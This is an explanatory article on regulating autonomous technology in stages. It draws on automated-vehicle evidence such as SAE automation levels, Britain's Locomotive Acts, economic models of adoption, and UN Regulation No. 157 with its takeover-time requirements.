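# Regulating increasingly autonomous AI in stages, and the evidence from automated vehicles

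## What staged regulation is and how autonomy is graded

Staged regulation is the practice of making rules for less autonomous machines, or permitting them, before doing the same for more autonomous ones. Governments have tried it most fully with cars. A regulator might let a car drive itself in slow motorway traffic, with someone in the driver's seat who can take over, and leave driverless city cars until later. The driverless city car is then a deferred stage, a level of autonomy for which the regulator has deliberately put off making rules. When a company builds such a car years later, is the regulator better prepared because it has overseen cars in traffic jams, or is the new car too different for that experience to help?

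Legislators now face a similar choice over AI systems, especially AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps for a user, often with tools such as a browser or email. Automated vehicles have a longer record. Engineers have graded their autonomy on a common scale since 2014, and some regulators have moved from one stage to the next.

### The six levels

The scale comes from SAE International, a professional body of engineers. SAE issued the current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), jointly with the standards organisation ISO. The levels depend on a few definitions, which the 2018 edition sets out at length.

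The dynamic driving task is everything a driver does from moment to moment in traffic: steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road, reacting to what is on it, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It does not include choosing the destination or deciding whether to travel. Fallback is the response when the system fails or is about to leave the conditions it can handle. Either a person takes over the driving, or a person or the system brings the car to a "minimal risk condition", such as being parked on the hard shoulder with its hazard lights on. The conditions a system can handle are its operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, areas, speeds, weather and times of day for which its maker designed it.

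| Level | Who does the driving task | Who performs the fallback | ODD | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Human | Human | Not applicable | A car with automatic emergency braking |
| 1, driver assistance | Human, while the system either steers or controls speed | Human | Limited | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2, partial | System steers and controls speed; human watches the road and supervises | Human | Limited | Traffic jam assist |
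| 3, conditional | System | Human, when the system asks | Limited | A car that drives itself in stop-and-go motorway traffic |
| 4, high | System | System | Limited | A Waymo robotaxi |
| 5, full | System | System | Any conditions a human driver could manage | None in service |

Emergency braking is Level 0 because it acts only momentarily, and the scale counts only sustained driving. Traffic jam assist, the Level 2 example in the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*, combines adaptive cruise control with lane centring, and the driver must keep watching throughout. At Level 3 the person may stop watching but must respond when the system requests it. If a Level 3 car in a traffic jam reaches a crash scene it cannot handle, it issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person prepares to steer around the wreck. A Level 4 car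 must handle such situations without human help. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, is the standard example, and Božović (2026), in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take*, starts from it to explain why Level 5 is so hard to reach.

In plainer words, Level 2 is a supervised system, and Levels 4 and 5 are driverless systems.

A feature's level reflects what its maker intends, not how well the car drives, and SAE International says no practical set of tests could establish the level conclusively. Someone who has fallen asleep at the wheel of a Level 3 car still counts as the person ready to take over. The level also applies to the feature in use rather than the vehicle, so a single car might offer Level 1 cruise control, Level 3 driving in traffic jams and Level 4 valet parking. When a regulator writes rules by level, makers therefore have considerable influence over which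 rules apply to them. A company that tells its customers to watch the road and stay responsible can classify its system as Level 2, which keeps it outside any rules that begin at Level 3, even if the car seldom needs their help.

SAE also did not intend the numbers as a sequence. They name different divisions of labour, and SAE denies that they imply any ranking by merit, sophistication or "order of deployment". Mark Fagan, who leads an autonomous vehicle policy programme at Harvard, would keep Level 3 to a minimum. In an interview, The Regulatory Review's *The Road Ahead for Autonomous Vehicle Regulation*, he called it the greatest challenge for policymakers, because they must decide when the human has to step in and who is responsible for a crash. At Level 4 the developer and operator carry the whole responsibility. If Fagan is right, a regulator that takes the levels in numerical order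 will spend its early years on a problem that driverless cars do not have.

### Why a higher level can mean less danger

SAE describes who drives and where the car drives as independent questions, and concedes that its scale combines them into a single number for simplicity.

A driverless shuttle that circles a business park at 12 km/h has a higher automation level than a Level 3 car that drives itself on a motorway at 130 km/h. But the car moves almost eleven times as fast, so it carries about 117 times as much energy per kilogram into a collision. If a person needs five seconds to look up, understand the scene and take the wheel, the car travels 180 metres in that time and the shuttle travels 17. The shuttle can also deal with most problems by stopping, which is often unsafe for a car in the fast lane.

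The shuttle may still be unsafe, because it may share its route with pedestrians and nobody on board has the job of stepping in when it makes a mistake. The example shows that the level alone is a poor guide to risk. SAE illustrates this with the airport people mover, which has run without a driver for decades on an enclosed track. A Level 3 car that drives on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, is much harder to build.

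### Four ways to stage the rules

Because autonomy and operating conditions vary separately, a regulator can hold back the harder cases in several ways, and real schemes often combine them:

- It can stage by level of autonomy, allowing Level 3 systems while it forbids driverless ones or has no rules for them.
- It can stage by operating limits, so that a system may run only below a certain speed, on certain roads or in good weather. The United Nations' rule for Level 3 cars began this way, with a cap of 60 km/h.
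- It can stage by scale, with a cap on the size of a fleet or on sales.
- It can stage by phase of testing: with a safety driver, then without one, then in service to the public, roughly as California's permits do.

The last of these differs from staging by level, because a car built for Level 4 remains Level 4 on SAE's scale even while a test driver supervises it.

A regulator learns different things from these methods. When it raises a speed cap, the person and the machine keep the same roles, so records of how people responded to takeover requests at the lower speed are still relevant at the higher one. When it moves from Level 3 to driverless cars, nobody is there to take over, and those records lose most of their use. The regulator then needs to know how the car handles its own failures, which the earlier stage showed only in part.

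A cap on scale limits the harm a bad design can do, but it also delays the discovery of rare faults. Suppose a design causes one serious crash in every 30 million kilometres. Fifty cars that each cover 60,000 kilometres a year drive 3 million in total, so the regulator would wait about ten years, on average, to see a crash. With 5,000 cars, it would see one about every five weeks. A small pilot with no serious crashes is therefore weak evidence of how safe a large fleet would be, at least where the failures that matter are rare.

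### Type approval, self-certification and permits

Each stage also needs a legal point at which it takes effect, and that point differs between countries. Under type approval, the European system, a public authority checks a vehicle design against the regulations before sale. If the design passes, the maker may sell every vehicle built to that design. The United States uses self-certification, in which the maker declares that a vehicle meets the federal safety standards and the government checks afterwards through tests, defect investigations and recalls. A permit lets a company operate, often with particular vehicles on particular roads, and the authority that grants it can attach conditions or revoke it.

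Postponing a rule therefore has nearly opposite effects in the two systems. Under type approval, a maker whose design fits no regulation will usually struggle to sell it, so postponing the rule tends to delay the car as well. Under self-certification, a maker may generally sell anything the standards don't forbid, so the car can go on sale before the rule is written. But European authorities can grant exemptions for new technology, and older American standards that assume a steering wheel can block a car built without one.

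In the United States, permits come mostly from the states. *Robots on the Road* (2023), by the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, explains that the federal government sets standards for the vehicle, while states control licensing, registration, insurance and testing. It adds that cities sometimes make their own rules, which state or federal law may override. A state can therefore run a strict permit scheme for a car that no federal official has approved. Fagan described the federal government's role up to 2026 as limited to voluntary guidelines, and wants it to define and certify the safety requirements itself.

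### Three tests of readiness

Almost any regulator can call itself prepared. Three questions make the claim checkable, for cars and for other machines:

- Were rules for the next stage in force before that stage reached the public? A consultation or a draft bill does not count. The date to compare is the day people could first buy the system, ride in it or meet it on the street outside a supervised test.
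- Did the regulator have data and powers that fitted that stage? A count of how often drivers took over says little about a car with no driver, and the power to fine a driver is worth nothing when there is none.
- Could the regulator respond to the first serious failure? It would need to find out what happened without depending on the company's account, to restrict or stop the vehicles quickly, and to have some basis for deciding when they could return.

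A regulator can pass one of these three tests and fail another. Even passing all three would not prove that the stages caused the result, since a well-staffed agency might have done as well without them. Judging whether the stages helped therefore depends heavily on comparison with places that skipped them or legislated early for driverless vehicles.

### Britain's Locomotive Acts

Britain faced an early version of this problem with steam engines on ordinary roads. In the preamble to the *Locomotive Act 1861*, Parliament wrote that their use was "likely to become common" and that existing road laws were ill suited to them. Section 11 set speed limits of 10 miles an hour on highways and 5 in towns and villages.

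Four years later Parliament cut the limits to 4 and 2 miles an hour. It also required a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. The 1865 wording, which Mental Floss reprints in *Ridiculous U.K. Traffic Laws of Yore*, covered engines propelled "by Steam or any other than Animal Power", so it also applied to petrol cars, which were first built about twenty years later. The *Highways and Locomotives (Amendment) Act* of 1878 dropped the flag requirement in England and reduced the walker's distance to 20 yards, but kept the speed limits.

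By 1896 light motor cars were in use in France and America, and ministers wanted them in Britain. Lord Harris told the House of Lords that the existing law prevented the use "and consequently the manufacture" of such vehicles (Hansard, *HL Deb 23 March 1896 vol 38 c1584*). In the Commons that June, Henry Chaplin, the minister whose department was to regulate the new cars, complained that England was "greatly behind other countries". Chaplin was promoting a bill, so he had reason to make the old law look bad. According to Hansard (*HC Deb 30 June 1896 vol 42 cc437-46*), he also wrongly told members that the person walking ahead of a vehicle still had to wave a red flag. Parliament had removed that duty in England eighteen years earlier, but some local authorities had continued to demand flags, which may explain his mistake.

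The members who spoke after Chaplin argued about staging. Henry Hobhouse wanted a lower weight limit, so that experiments could begin on a small scale, and a speed limit fixed in the statute. Anthony Mundella wanted speed left to regulations that officials could change as the invention developed. Parliament combined parts of both proposals in the *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896*, which freed vehicles under three tons from the old restrictions and set a ceiling of 14 miles an hour. Chaplin's department could lower that limit by regulation but could not raise it, and it lowered it to 12. Parliament had to pass another Act, in 1903, to allow speeds above 14.

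Of the three tests, Britain passed the one on timing, since its rules were in force some thirty years before the motor car reached its roads. But it failed on fit, because Parliament had written those rules for engines that weighed about ten tons, and until 1896 no official had the power to set a different speed for a light car.

Critics of early AI regulation often cite the red flag. *Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that the flag did lasting harm because it taught people to expect slow vehicles. It says that when the limits were lifted, pedestrians and riders did not get out of the way in time and many more of them were hurt. This is plausible, and it would count against any speed cap meant as a first stage, but the article gives no casualty figures. The history better supports a narrower complaint,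 that Parliament lowered the limits in 1865 and then left them alone for thirty-one years while the machines changed. Limits for heavy locomotives lasted even longer. In 1916, Commercial Motor's *The Law of Locomotives*, a barrister's guide, still warned drivers to keep to 4 miles an hour on the highway and 2 in town.

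## The arguments for and against leaving the hardest cases until later

Britain's Parliament capped the speed of road locomotives and then left the cap alone for a generation. People who favour staged regulation today want something more active, in which the regulator uses each stage to prepare for the next. Their argument has four premises:

- An early stage yields information, because some faults show up only when a machine works among the public.
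- It limits harm, because a slow car or a small fleet can hurt fewer people before somebody notices a bad design.
- It builds the regulator's skill. Officials who have investigated crashes and turned down weak applications will be better at both next time.
- The information and the skill carry over to later stages.

If all four premises are true, a regulator that takes the hardest cases last will be better prepared for them than one that takes them first. The premise about carrying over from one stage to the next matters most, because a regulator can run an excellent first stage and still start the next one from scratch.

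Critics dispute each premise. Regulators can't learn from a stage that companies skip. Waymo went straight to driverless cars, so a regulator that had planned to learn from Level 3 cars would have learned nothing about Waymo's. Staging by fleet size or by phase of testing largely avoids this problem, because even a company that skips Level 3 starts with a few cars and a test driver.

Companies can also design a system to stay below a regulatory boundary, for instance by keeping it at Level 2. This weakens the premise that officials will build skill in the early stages. If the most ambitious companies do this, officials will gain their experience from regulating the cautious ones.

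The premise about harm covers only the harm that the new machine causes. People also die in crashes that a better machine would have avoided, and a rule that keeps the machine off the road does not prevent those deaths.

Regulators' skills probably carry over from one stage to the next better than data such as takeover records. An agency that has learned to get crash logs out of a reluctant company can use that knowledge on any kind of vehicle. But officials may also wrongly conclude from an uneventful first stage that the technology is safe, when only the easy version was.

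### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology and society, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why regulators find it hard to act at the right time. While a technology is new and people can still change its course, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

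A lack of research only partly explains early ignorance about a technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that restates the dilemma, points out that young technologies are still changing and that their effects become evident only as companies build, deploy and scale them. Later, the rest of society has adjusted to the technology. One of Collingridge's examples was energy planning. Planners expect demand to grow, so they build extra power stations to be safe. Consumers get used to plentiful power and demand grows, which makes the forecast look right and the alternatives look risky.

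Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve this problem. He wanted decisions that people could cheaply reverse, and he called the cost of correcting a mistake its "control cost". According to Genus and Stirling, he recommended keeping several technical options open, preferring small units to large ones, and choosing the option with low fixed costs where the control cost is unknown. His examples of bad choices included nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle, which all took years to build and tied up a lot of capital in specialised equipment.

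A small robotaxi fleet does well by this standard, because an authority can take fifty cars off the road overnight and few people will miss them. Withdrawing 5,000 is harder if the city has since cut its night buses and people rely on the robotaxis instead.

Staging is therefore one way to escape the dilemma, because it lets regulators learn about a technology while it is still easy to control. It works only if the small stage reveals the harms that matter, and some harms come from scale itself. Regulators cannot learn from a trial of fifty cars what happens when a power cut strands thousands of them at junctions, all calling the same support centre.

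The dilemma also counts against leaving a stage without rules. While the regulator waits, companies keep hiring, investing and signing up customers, which makes the technology harder to control later. This danger is greater under self-certification than under type approval.

### The drug-approval model

In *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), Alex John London and David Danks, two philosophers at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed a scheme that takes account of the problem of transfer. They begin by arguing that ordinary vehicle standards are poorly suited to autonomous cars. A brake test works because engineers know the conditions in which brakes must perform. With older driving aids such as cruise control, a human decides whether the road is suitable. An autonomous car has to work out for itself what situation it is in, and nobody can list every possible situation in advance, so passing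 a fixed test gives weak assurance.

Doctors face similar ignorance about a new drug, which may work well in one group of patients and badly in another for reasons nobody yet understands. So London and Danks would have an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration approve vehicles in phases:

1. In early-phase testing, developers use simulations and closed tracks to find where the vehicle fails.
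2. In transitional testing, they take it onto real roads under close monitoring, start with ideal conditions and add difficulty.
3. In confirmatory testing, they measure its reliability in uncontrolled conditions, at first with trained engineers supervising.
4. After approval, the agency keeps monitoring the vehicle and can require changes.

Approval would cover only the conditions in which the vehicle had met the agency's benchmarks. London and Danks give the example of a delivery truck that runs between an airport and a few depots. Its owner would need new evidence to send the same truck, with the same software, to any address in a city, because the truck would face a wider range of situations. They treat hardware, software and the assumed conditions of use together, so a change to any of them requires a new evaluation. For the same reason, they put little weight on a claim of two million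 miles without an accident unless the developer can show where and in what conditions the vehicle drove them.

Under this scheme, the developer has to show each time that lessons carry over, and the regulator doesn't assume it. London and Danks still expect the agency's expertise to accumulate until it could design simulations and road tests for the whole industry. They would give it power to compel disclosure of all design and test data, with protection for trade secrets.

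They concede that the scheme would probably slow development and that it involves experiments on people who never agreed to take part, since a cyclist can't opt out of sharing the road the way a patient can refuse a trial drug. They reply that some learning on public roads is unavoidable, and that an agency with the power to stop the experiment is better than none. That seems right, but they argue from first principles and offer no evidence that a vehicle regulator has done this successfully. They also expect political resistance, because a few developers would bear the costs while the benefits would be spread thinly over everyone else.

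### What a trial is worth

A made-up example helps show how much depends on transfer. Suppose a new system has a 70% chance of being good and bringing 10 units of benefit a year at full scale, and a 30% chance of being bad and doing 30 units of harm a year. Immediate release has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2 units a year, so a regulator that can't learn more should refuse.

Now suppose the regulator runs a one-year trial at 5% of full scale. The expected loss from the trial is 5% of the full-scale loss, or 0.1 units. If the trial shows whether the system is good or bad, the regulator can release a good system and ban a bad one. Each later year is then worth an expected 0.7 × 10 = 7 units, which far outweighs the one-time loss of 0.1.

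If the trial provides no information about the later stage, the odds remain 70 to 30, full release is still worth −2 a year, and the gain disappears. Most real trials would fall in between. The table assumes that the trial is equally reliable for good and bad systems, and that the regulator follows its result only when doing so improves the expected outcome.

| How often the trial gives the right answer | Expected value of each later year |
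|---|---|
| 100% | 7 |
| 80% | 3.8 |
| 60% | 0.6 |
| 50% (a coin toss) | 0 |

The value reaches zero at about 56%. Below that, a pass isn't strong enough evidence to justify release, because the harm from a bad system is three times the benefit from a good one.

A misleading trial can leave the regulator worse off than no trial. Suppose the test conditions are so easy that every system passes, and officials trust the result. They then release a system worth −2 a year, which they would otherwise have refused.

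Even when the trial works, the public goes without 9.5 units of benefit during the trial year in the 70% of cases where the system is good. Averaged over both cases, the trial withholds 6.65 units of benefit and prevents 8.55 units of harm, so it is worth running, but the net gain is only 1.9 units.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

The example assumes that a small trial can settle the matter. Economists who have modelled the question, mostly with AI in mind, disagree about where knowledge of harm comes from, so their advice differs.

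In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) imagine an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to cause a disaster. If it does, some sectors that have switched can't switch back, and the damage grows with the power of the technology. Society learns by waiting, since every year without a disaster makes one less likely.

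In this model, a sector should switch once its extra output today exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck. That expected loss is the chance of a disaster now, times the chance that the sector can't go back, times the loss if it can't. Sectors where damage would be small meet this condition earlier than dangerous ones.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with an example in which there is initially a 20% chance that a disaster lies ahead, any such disaster takes an average of 20 years to arrive, and there is a 50% chance that a sector can't return to the old technology. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one still lies ahead falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves 1.8 points faster.

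When the potential damage is large, a better technology should spread more slowly. A more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and a short delay sacrifices little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. In sectors where the new technology would still produce more than it destroyed, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

Unregulated firms switch to a new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage it causes. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that a regulator can do better by letting low-damage sectors choose freely and barring high-damage sectors from using the technology until a set date. This proof supports leaving the hardest cases until later, but it requires the regulator to know roughly which cases those are. It does not support the claim that early stages yield information, because the model assumes that the regulator would learn just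 as much if nobody used the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman made that assumption for simplicity, and say that early use might in reality teach people about misuse or safe use.

Joshua Gans, another economist, changed that assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) and reached nearly the opposite recommendation. His model has two periods, and harm can be discovered only through use. The chance of discovering it in the first period equals the level of use as a share of full scale, so a 5% trial of a harmful system has a 5% chance of revealing the harm.

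Under this model, the small trial of the made-up system becomes worthless. A year with no observed harm lowers the chance that the system is bad only from 30% to 28.9%, and full release still has an expected value of about −1.6 a year. The trial would have to reach 22% of full scale before a year without harm justified a wider release. Over two years, with no discounting, the regulator does best to release the system fully at once. It accepts an expected loss of 2 in the first year for an expected gain of 7 in the second, because it can withdraw the system if it proves harmful.

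That calculation assumes the regulator can withdraw the system after releasing it. If the release is permanent, the hypothetical system has a negative expected value at every scale, and the regulator should refuse it. Gans finds more generally that irreversibility makes optimists more cautious, while pessimists may still gain from a limited release they can learn from.

Vehicles probably fall between these models. Engineers can learn about sensors and brakes on a test track, but it is harder to learn there how pedestrians and other drivers change their behaviour around driverless cars. Gans makes the same point about AI that interacts with people. Regulators can also order cars off the road, which favours earlier release, whereas a company that publishes an AI model for anyone to download can't take it back.

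### A hard limit on scale

Acemoglu, Lensman and Gans assume that the regulator has good information about the technology. In practice, the company usually knows more and has reasons to keep going. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), Koh and Sanguanmoo looked for the policy with the best worst-case result when the regulator doesn't know what the company will learn, how fast it will learn, or whether there is anything to learn.

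They found that it has two parts, a fixed fee to enter and a hard quota on how far the company may develop or deploy the technology. Below the quota, the company pays nothing extra for going further, so it is free to respond to bad news. Whenever it chooses to stop, the regulator would have wanted it to stop too. This is how they interpret a regulatory sandbox, a scheme that lets companies test products within set limits under lighter rules.

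The quota deals with what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. A company that has had no accidents grows slightly more confident each month, just enough to continue. A regulator with the same evidence would stop, because it also cares about harm to others. A tax that rises steadily with scale may not stop the company, and Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the resulting losses can be unlimited. This could easily happen with technologies whose harms are rare and severe, since long periods without accidents are normal for them even when they are dangerous.

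The proof covers the case in which the company learns nothing before it reaches the quota. A quota can therefore be worth having even if the critics are right that early stages teach little, because it still limits the damage. When the regulator can learn too, the best quota depends on the regulator's own beliefs, not the company's confidence. An agency without the expertise to form its own beliefs has no sound basis for raising the quota to open the next stage.

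A second paper, *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), allows for both kinds of learning, from use and from the passage of time. It also lets the two interact, since a side effect of wide use may take years to appear. The best policy is now an "adaptive speed limit", which caps how far a company can scale up in each period and changes as evidence arrives. Among policies with the best worst-case result, it is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace partway through. This matters because companies will try to exploit a limit they expect the regulator to abandon.

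Both papers assume that nobody can reverse the technology's growth, which is too pessimistic for a fleet of cars. They also leave practical difficulties open, and the 2026 paper does not settle where the limits should be, who should set them or how anyone would enforce them. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not argue for maximum caution, and they judge that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the largest AI systems was premature.

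### The people who wait

*The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, is the best-known attempt to estimate how many people would die because of delays in introducing automated cars. It compares allowing the cars on sale once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Across a wide range of possible futures, the earlier release nearly always saved more lives.

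Simple arithmetic shows where such a result comes from. Suppose a country has 40,000 road deaths a year and automated cars would do a tenth of the driving. Cars that are 10% safer would save 400 lives a year, and cars that are 90% safer would save 3,600. If the safer cars are ten years away regardless, waiting for them means 4,000 more deaths. If early release would bring the safer cars forward by two years, because experience on real roads improves them, waiting means 10,400 more deaths. That assumption about road experience accounts for 6,400 of the 10,400.

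Kalra and Groves made their forecast three years before Waymo opened its driverless taxis to the general public, so they had to assume how fast the cars would improve and how many people would use them. Their comparison also assumes that a regulator can recognise a car that is 10% safer, which may take an enormous number of test miles. Early crashes could also set the technology back. London and Danks warn that people who see unreliable vehicles cause deaths may distrust the whole market.

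Even if the forecast is right, it counts more against a very high entry standard than against stages. A regulator could admit cars that are 10% safer and still cap the size of each fleet for the first year. The number of lives lost to delay would then depend on how quickly the regulator raised the cap. Delay does the most harm when a stage has no end date or test for ending it, as with the locomotive limits after 1865.

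### What each side expects to find

Supporters of staging expect that regulators who opened one stage at a time had rules for driverless cars in force before the cars reached the public. They expect those rules to reuse earlier work, such as reporting duties and test methods that officials had already tried. They also expect that the first serious failure happened in a small fleet, and that the regulator could find out what went wrong and stop the cars without the company's help. They expect places without stages to have done worse on all of these points.

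Critics expect to find that few companies used the early-stage rules and that officials had to write the rules for driverless cars from scratch. They expect that makers kept their systems just below the threshold for stricter duties. They also expect that driverless services grew sooner in places without staged rules, with no more deaths per mile, and that countries that legislated early were just as well prepared as those that waited.

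The timing of the failures can also help test these arguments. If Gans is right that people learn about faults through wide use, serious ones should have surfaced mainly after fleets grew, however long the pilots lasted. If waiting is enough to reveal them, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume, regulators that held off should have learned about them without large fleets of their own, perhaps by watching other countries.

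## The UN rules: from a 60 km/h limit to driverless vehicles

Japan, most of Europe and several dozen other countries introduced their rules for self-driving cars in stages based on speed. Their governments write vehicle rules together at the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body in Geneva. Under a 1958 treaty, when one country approves a vehicle design under a UN regulation, the other countries that apply that regulation accept the approval. A working party called GRVA drafts the rules on automation.

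In June 2020 the forum adopted Regulation No. 157, which let cars drive themselves in a motorway lane at up to 60 km/h. The introduction to the United Nations' *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) calls the regulation the "first regulatory step" for automated driving. In June 2026 the forum adopted rules for automated vehicles in general, including those with no driver.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The forum sets out a work plan for vehicles at Level 3 and above |
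| 24 June 2020 | The forum adopts Regulation No. 157, with a 60 km/h limit |
| September 2020 | Germany proposes 130 km/h |
| 22 January 2021 | No. 157 takes effect |
| December 2021 | Germany approves Mercedes's Drive Pilot |
| May 2022 | Mercedes starts selling Drive Pilot |
| June 2022 | The forum adopts the 130 km/h amendment |
| 4 January 2023 | The amendment takes effect |
| March 2024 | BMW starts selling Personal Pilot L3, which works up to 60 km/h |
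| Early 2025 | Mercedes raises Drive Pilot's top speed to 95 km/h |
| Early 2026 | Mercedes and BMW withdraw their systems |
| 24 June 2026 | The forum adopts two sets of rules for automated driving, with or without a driver |

United Nations treaty records list 57 parties that apply No. 157, including the European Union, Britain, Japan and Australia. The United States, Canada and China are not among them, but their officials take part in the working party and helped shape the rule.

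### What Regulation No. 157 requires

UN Regulation No. 157 covers Level 3 cars. The driver can activate the system only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version applied only to passenger cars and kept them in one lane.

Much of the text concerns the handover back to the driver, which works like this:

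1. The car issues a transition demand, which is a request to take over, and keeps driving.
2. If the driver does not respond, the car makes the warning stronger within four seconds.
3. If the driver still does not respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the first request. It turns on the hazard lights and brakes to a halt, usually in its own lane and fairly gently, at up to 4 metres per second squared. After a severe failure it may start this at once.

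The car must also check that the driver is available to take over. The driver must stay in the seat with the belt fastened. At least every 30 seconds, the car must detect two signs that the driver is available, such as a blink, a deliberate head movement or a touch of the controls. If it does not, it warns the driver, and after 15 more seconds it demands a takeover. A driver may therefore watch a film on the car's screen but may not sleep. The film must stop when the car demands a takeover.

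No. 157 sets numerical limits for some emergencies. When another vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a collision if the time to impact, as the other vehicle enters the lane, is longer than

*v* / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared covers *v*²/12 metres, relative to the other vehicle, while it sheds that difference. It covers another 0.35 × *v* before the brakes take hold. Dividing the total distance by *v* gives the formula. If the other vehicle is 30 km/h slower, the limit is about 1.04 seconds. A test engineer can stage that on a track and see whether the car passes.

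Every car also carries a recorder that logs when the system was on, when it issued a takeover request and when it began an emergency stop. GRVA settled the recorder's purpose only in September 2022, according to *UN R157* (2022), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that reprints the working party's session reports. The main aims are to monitor safety and establish when the system was in control. Courts may use the data to assign liability, but the working party did not design the recorder for that.

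An annex requires the maker to show the approval authority that it manages safety throughout the car's life, and to report critical incidents after sale.

### Why 60 km/h, and why 130

The original rule's 60 km/h cap limited how much the system depended on the human driver. A car braking at 4 metres per second squared stops in 35 metres from 60 km/h, but needs 163 metres from 130 km/h. The rule required sensors that could detect at least 46 metres ahead, so a car at the capped speed could stop within that range even if the driver never responded. Traffic around it would usually be slow too, which makes stopping in the lane less dangerous.

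Germany proposed raising the 60 km/h limit to 130 km/h in September 2020, four months before the original rule took effect. GlobalAutoRegs' *ALKS* (2020) reproduces the discussion. Delegates from the European Commission and ten governments, including France, Britain and China, broadly supported the proposal. Switzerland objected that a change would be counterproductive because it was already revising its traffic rules around 60 km/h. Japan, Canada and the United States did not support the proposal either, citing the forum's 2019 work plan, which set other priorities. A delegate from an organisation called SAFE warned that approval authorities and the test houses they rely on faced difficulties with Level 3 systems in general.

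Switzerland's objection shows a drawback of regulating in stages that tends to be missing from the theoretical arguments. A country that adapts its laws to the first stage has to adapt them again for the next, and in this case the proposal for the next stage came before the first had begun.

A special group led by Britain spent 2021 on the hazards of higher speeds. It considered following distances and how to keep small speed changes from growing into waves of braking down a line of cars. It also worked on collisions with pedestrians and wrong-way drivers, and on how a car should slow down when its sensors or brakes lose performance. France raised the concern that a car with worn or replaced tyres may not brake as well as it did in its approval test. In May 2022 the group was still settling the lane-change requirements for systems that drive above 60 km/h.

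These are sensible engineering questions, but the session reports mention no evidence from cars in service. Hardly any such cars were on the road. Honda had leased 100 cars with a Level 3 traffic-jam system in Japan from March 2021, and Mercedes began selling Drive Pilot in Germany on 17 May 2022. GRVA approved the higher limit at a meeting that began six days later. The forum therefore more than doubled the speed limit without learning from public use of cars under the old one.

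That counts against the claim that regulators open the next stage because they have learned something from the previous one. It does not make the decision wrong, because much of what matters at 130 km/h, such as sensor range and braking distance, is easier to study on a test track than in a traffic jam. The 60 km/h rule helped by giving the group a finished legal text that it could amend clause by clause instead of starting again. The forum also amended this text to cover lorries and buses. That supplement took effect in June 2022, according to GlobalAutoRegs, six months before the new speed limit.

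### How long people take to resume control

The ten-second minimum in No. 157 depends on how quickly a person can return to driving. Researchers have studied this mostly in simulators. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people to take back control when nothing urgent was happening. They took about 2 to 26 seconds, with a median of about 4.5 seconds when they had been doing nothing else and about 6 when they had been reading.

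Zhang, de Winter, Varotto and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving*. The studies' average take-over times ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. People responded faster when the situation was urgent and more slowly when they were holding a phone or tablet.

In *"Take over!"* (2013), Gold, Damböck, Lorenz and colleagues gave some drivers five seconds to take over from the automation before they reached an obstacle, and others seven. The drivers with five seconds decided sooner but drove worse. *Transition to Manual* (2014), by Merat, Jamson, Lai and colleagues, found that drivers' steering took 35 to 40 seconds to become steady after the automation switched off.

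So ten seconds is enough for most people to take the wheel, though not for the slowest, and many need longer to drive normally again. Simulator studies may also overestimate how well drivers respond, since participants know that something is going to happen. Someone who has commuted in a Level 3 car for a year without a single request to take over might respond more slowly. A first stage with many cars on the road could have shown whether this happens.

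A car covers 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h in the ten seconds that No. 157 normally gives the driver to take over. If its sensors have a range of 200 metres, a car travelling at 130 km/h has only 5.5 seconds between detecting a stationary obstacle and reaching it. The driver can't be relied on to take over in that time, so the car has to deal with the obstacle alone.

This makes the boundary between Level 3 and driverless cars less sharp than it appears from the definitions. Records of how a Level 3 car stopped itself when the driver did not respond to a takeover request, or when there was no time to make one, would help a regulator of driverless cars, though records of drivers taking over may be of little use.

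### Drive Pilot and Personal Pilot

Mercedes offered Drive Pilot on the S-Class and the electric EQS. On the S-Class it cost €5,000 before tax, or €5,950 including tax. It worked on about 13,000 kilometres of German motorway, in heavy traffic, by day and at up to 60 km/h. It did not work in tunnels, roadworks or heavy rain. BMW's Personal Pilot L3 cost €6,000 on the 7 Series and had the same top speed, but it also worked in the dark. From early 2025, Drive Pilot could reach 95 km/h if the car stayed in the right-hand lane behind another vehicle.

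In early 2026, Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class, and BMW dropped Personal Pilot L3 from the revised 7 Series. Both companies focused on supervised systems instead. Press reports attributed Mercedes's decision to weak demand and high costs.

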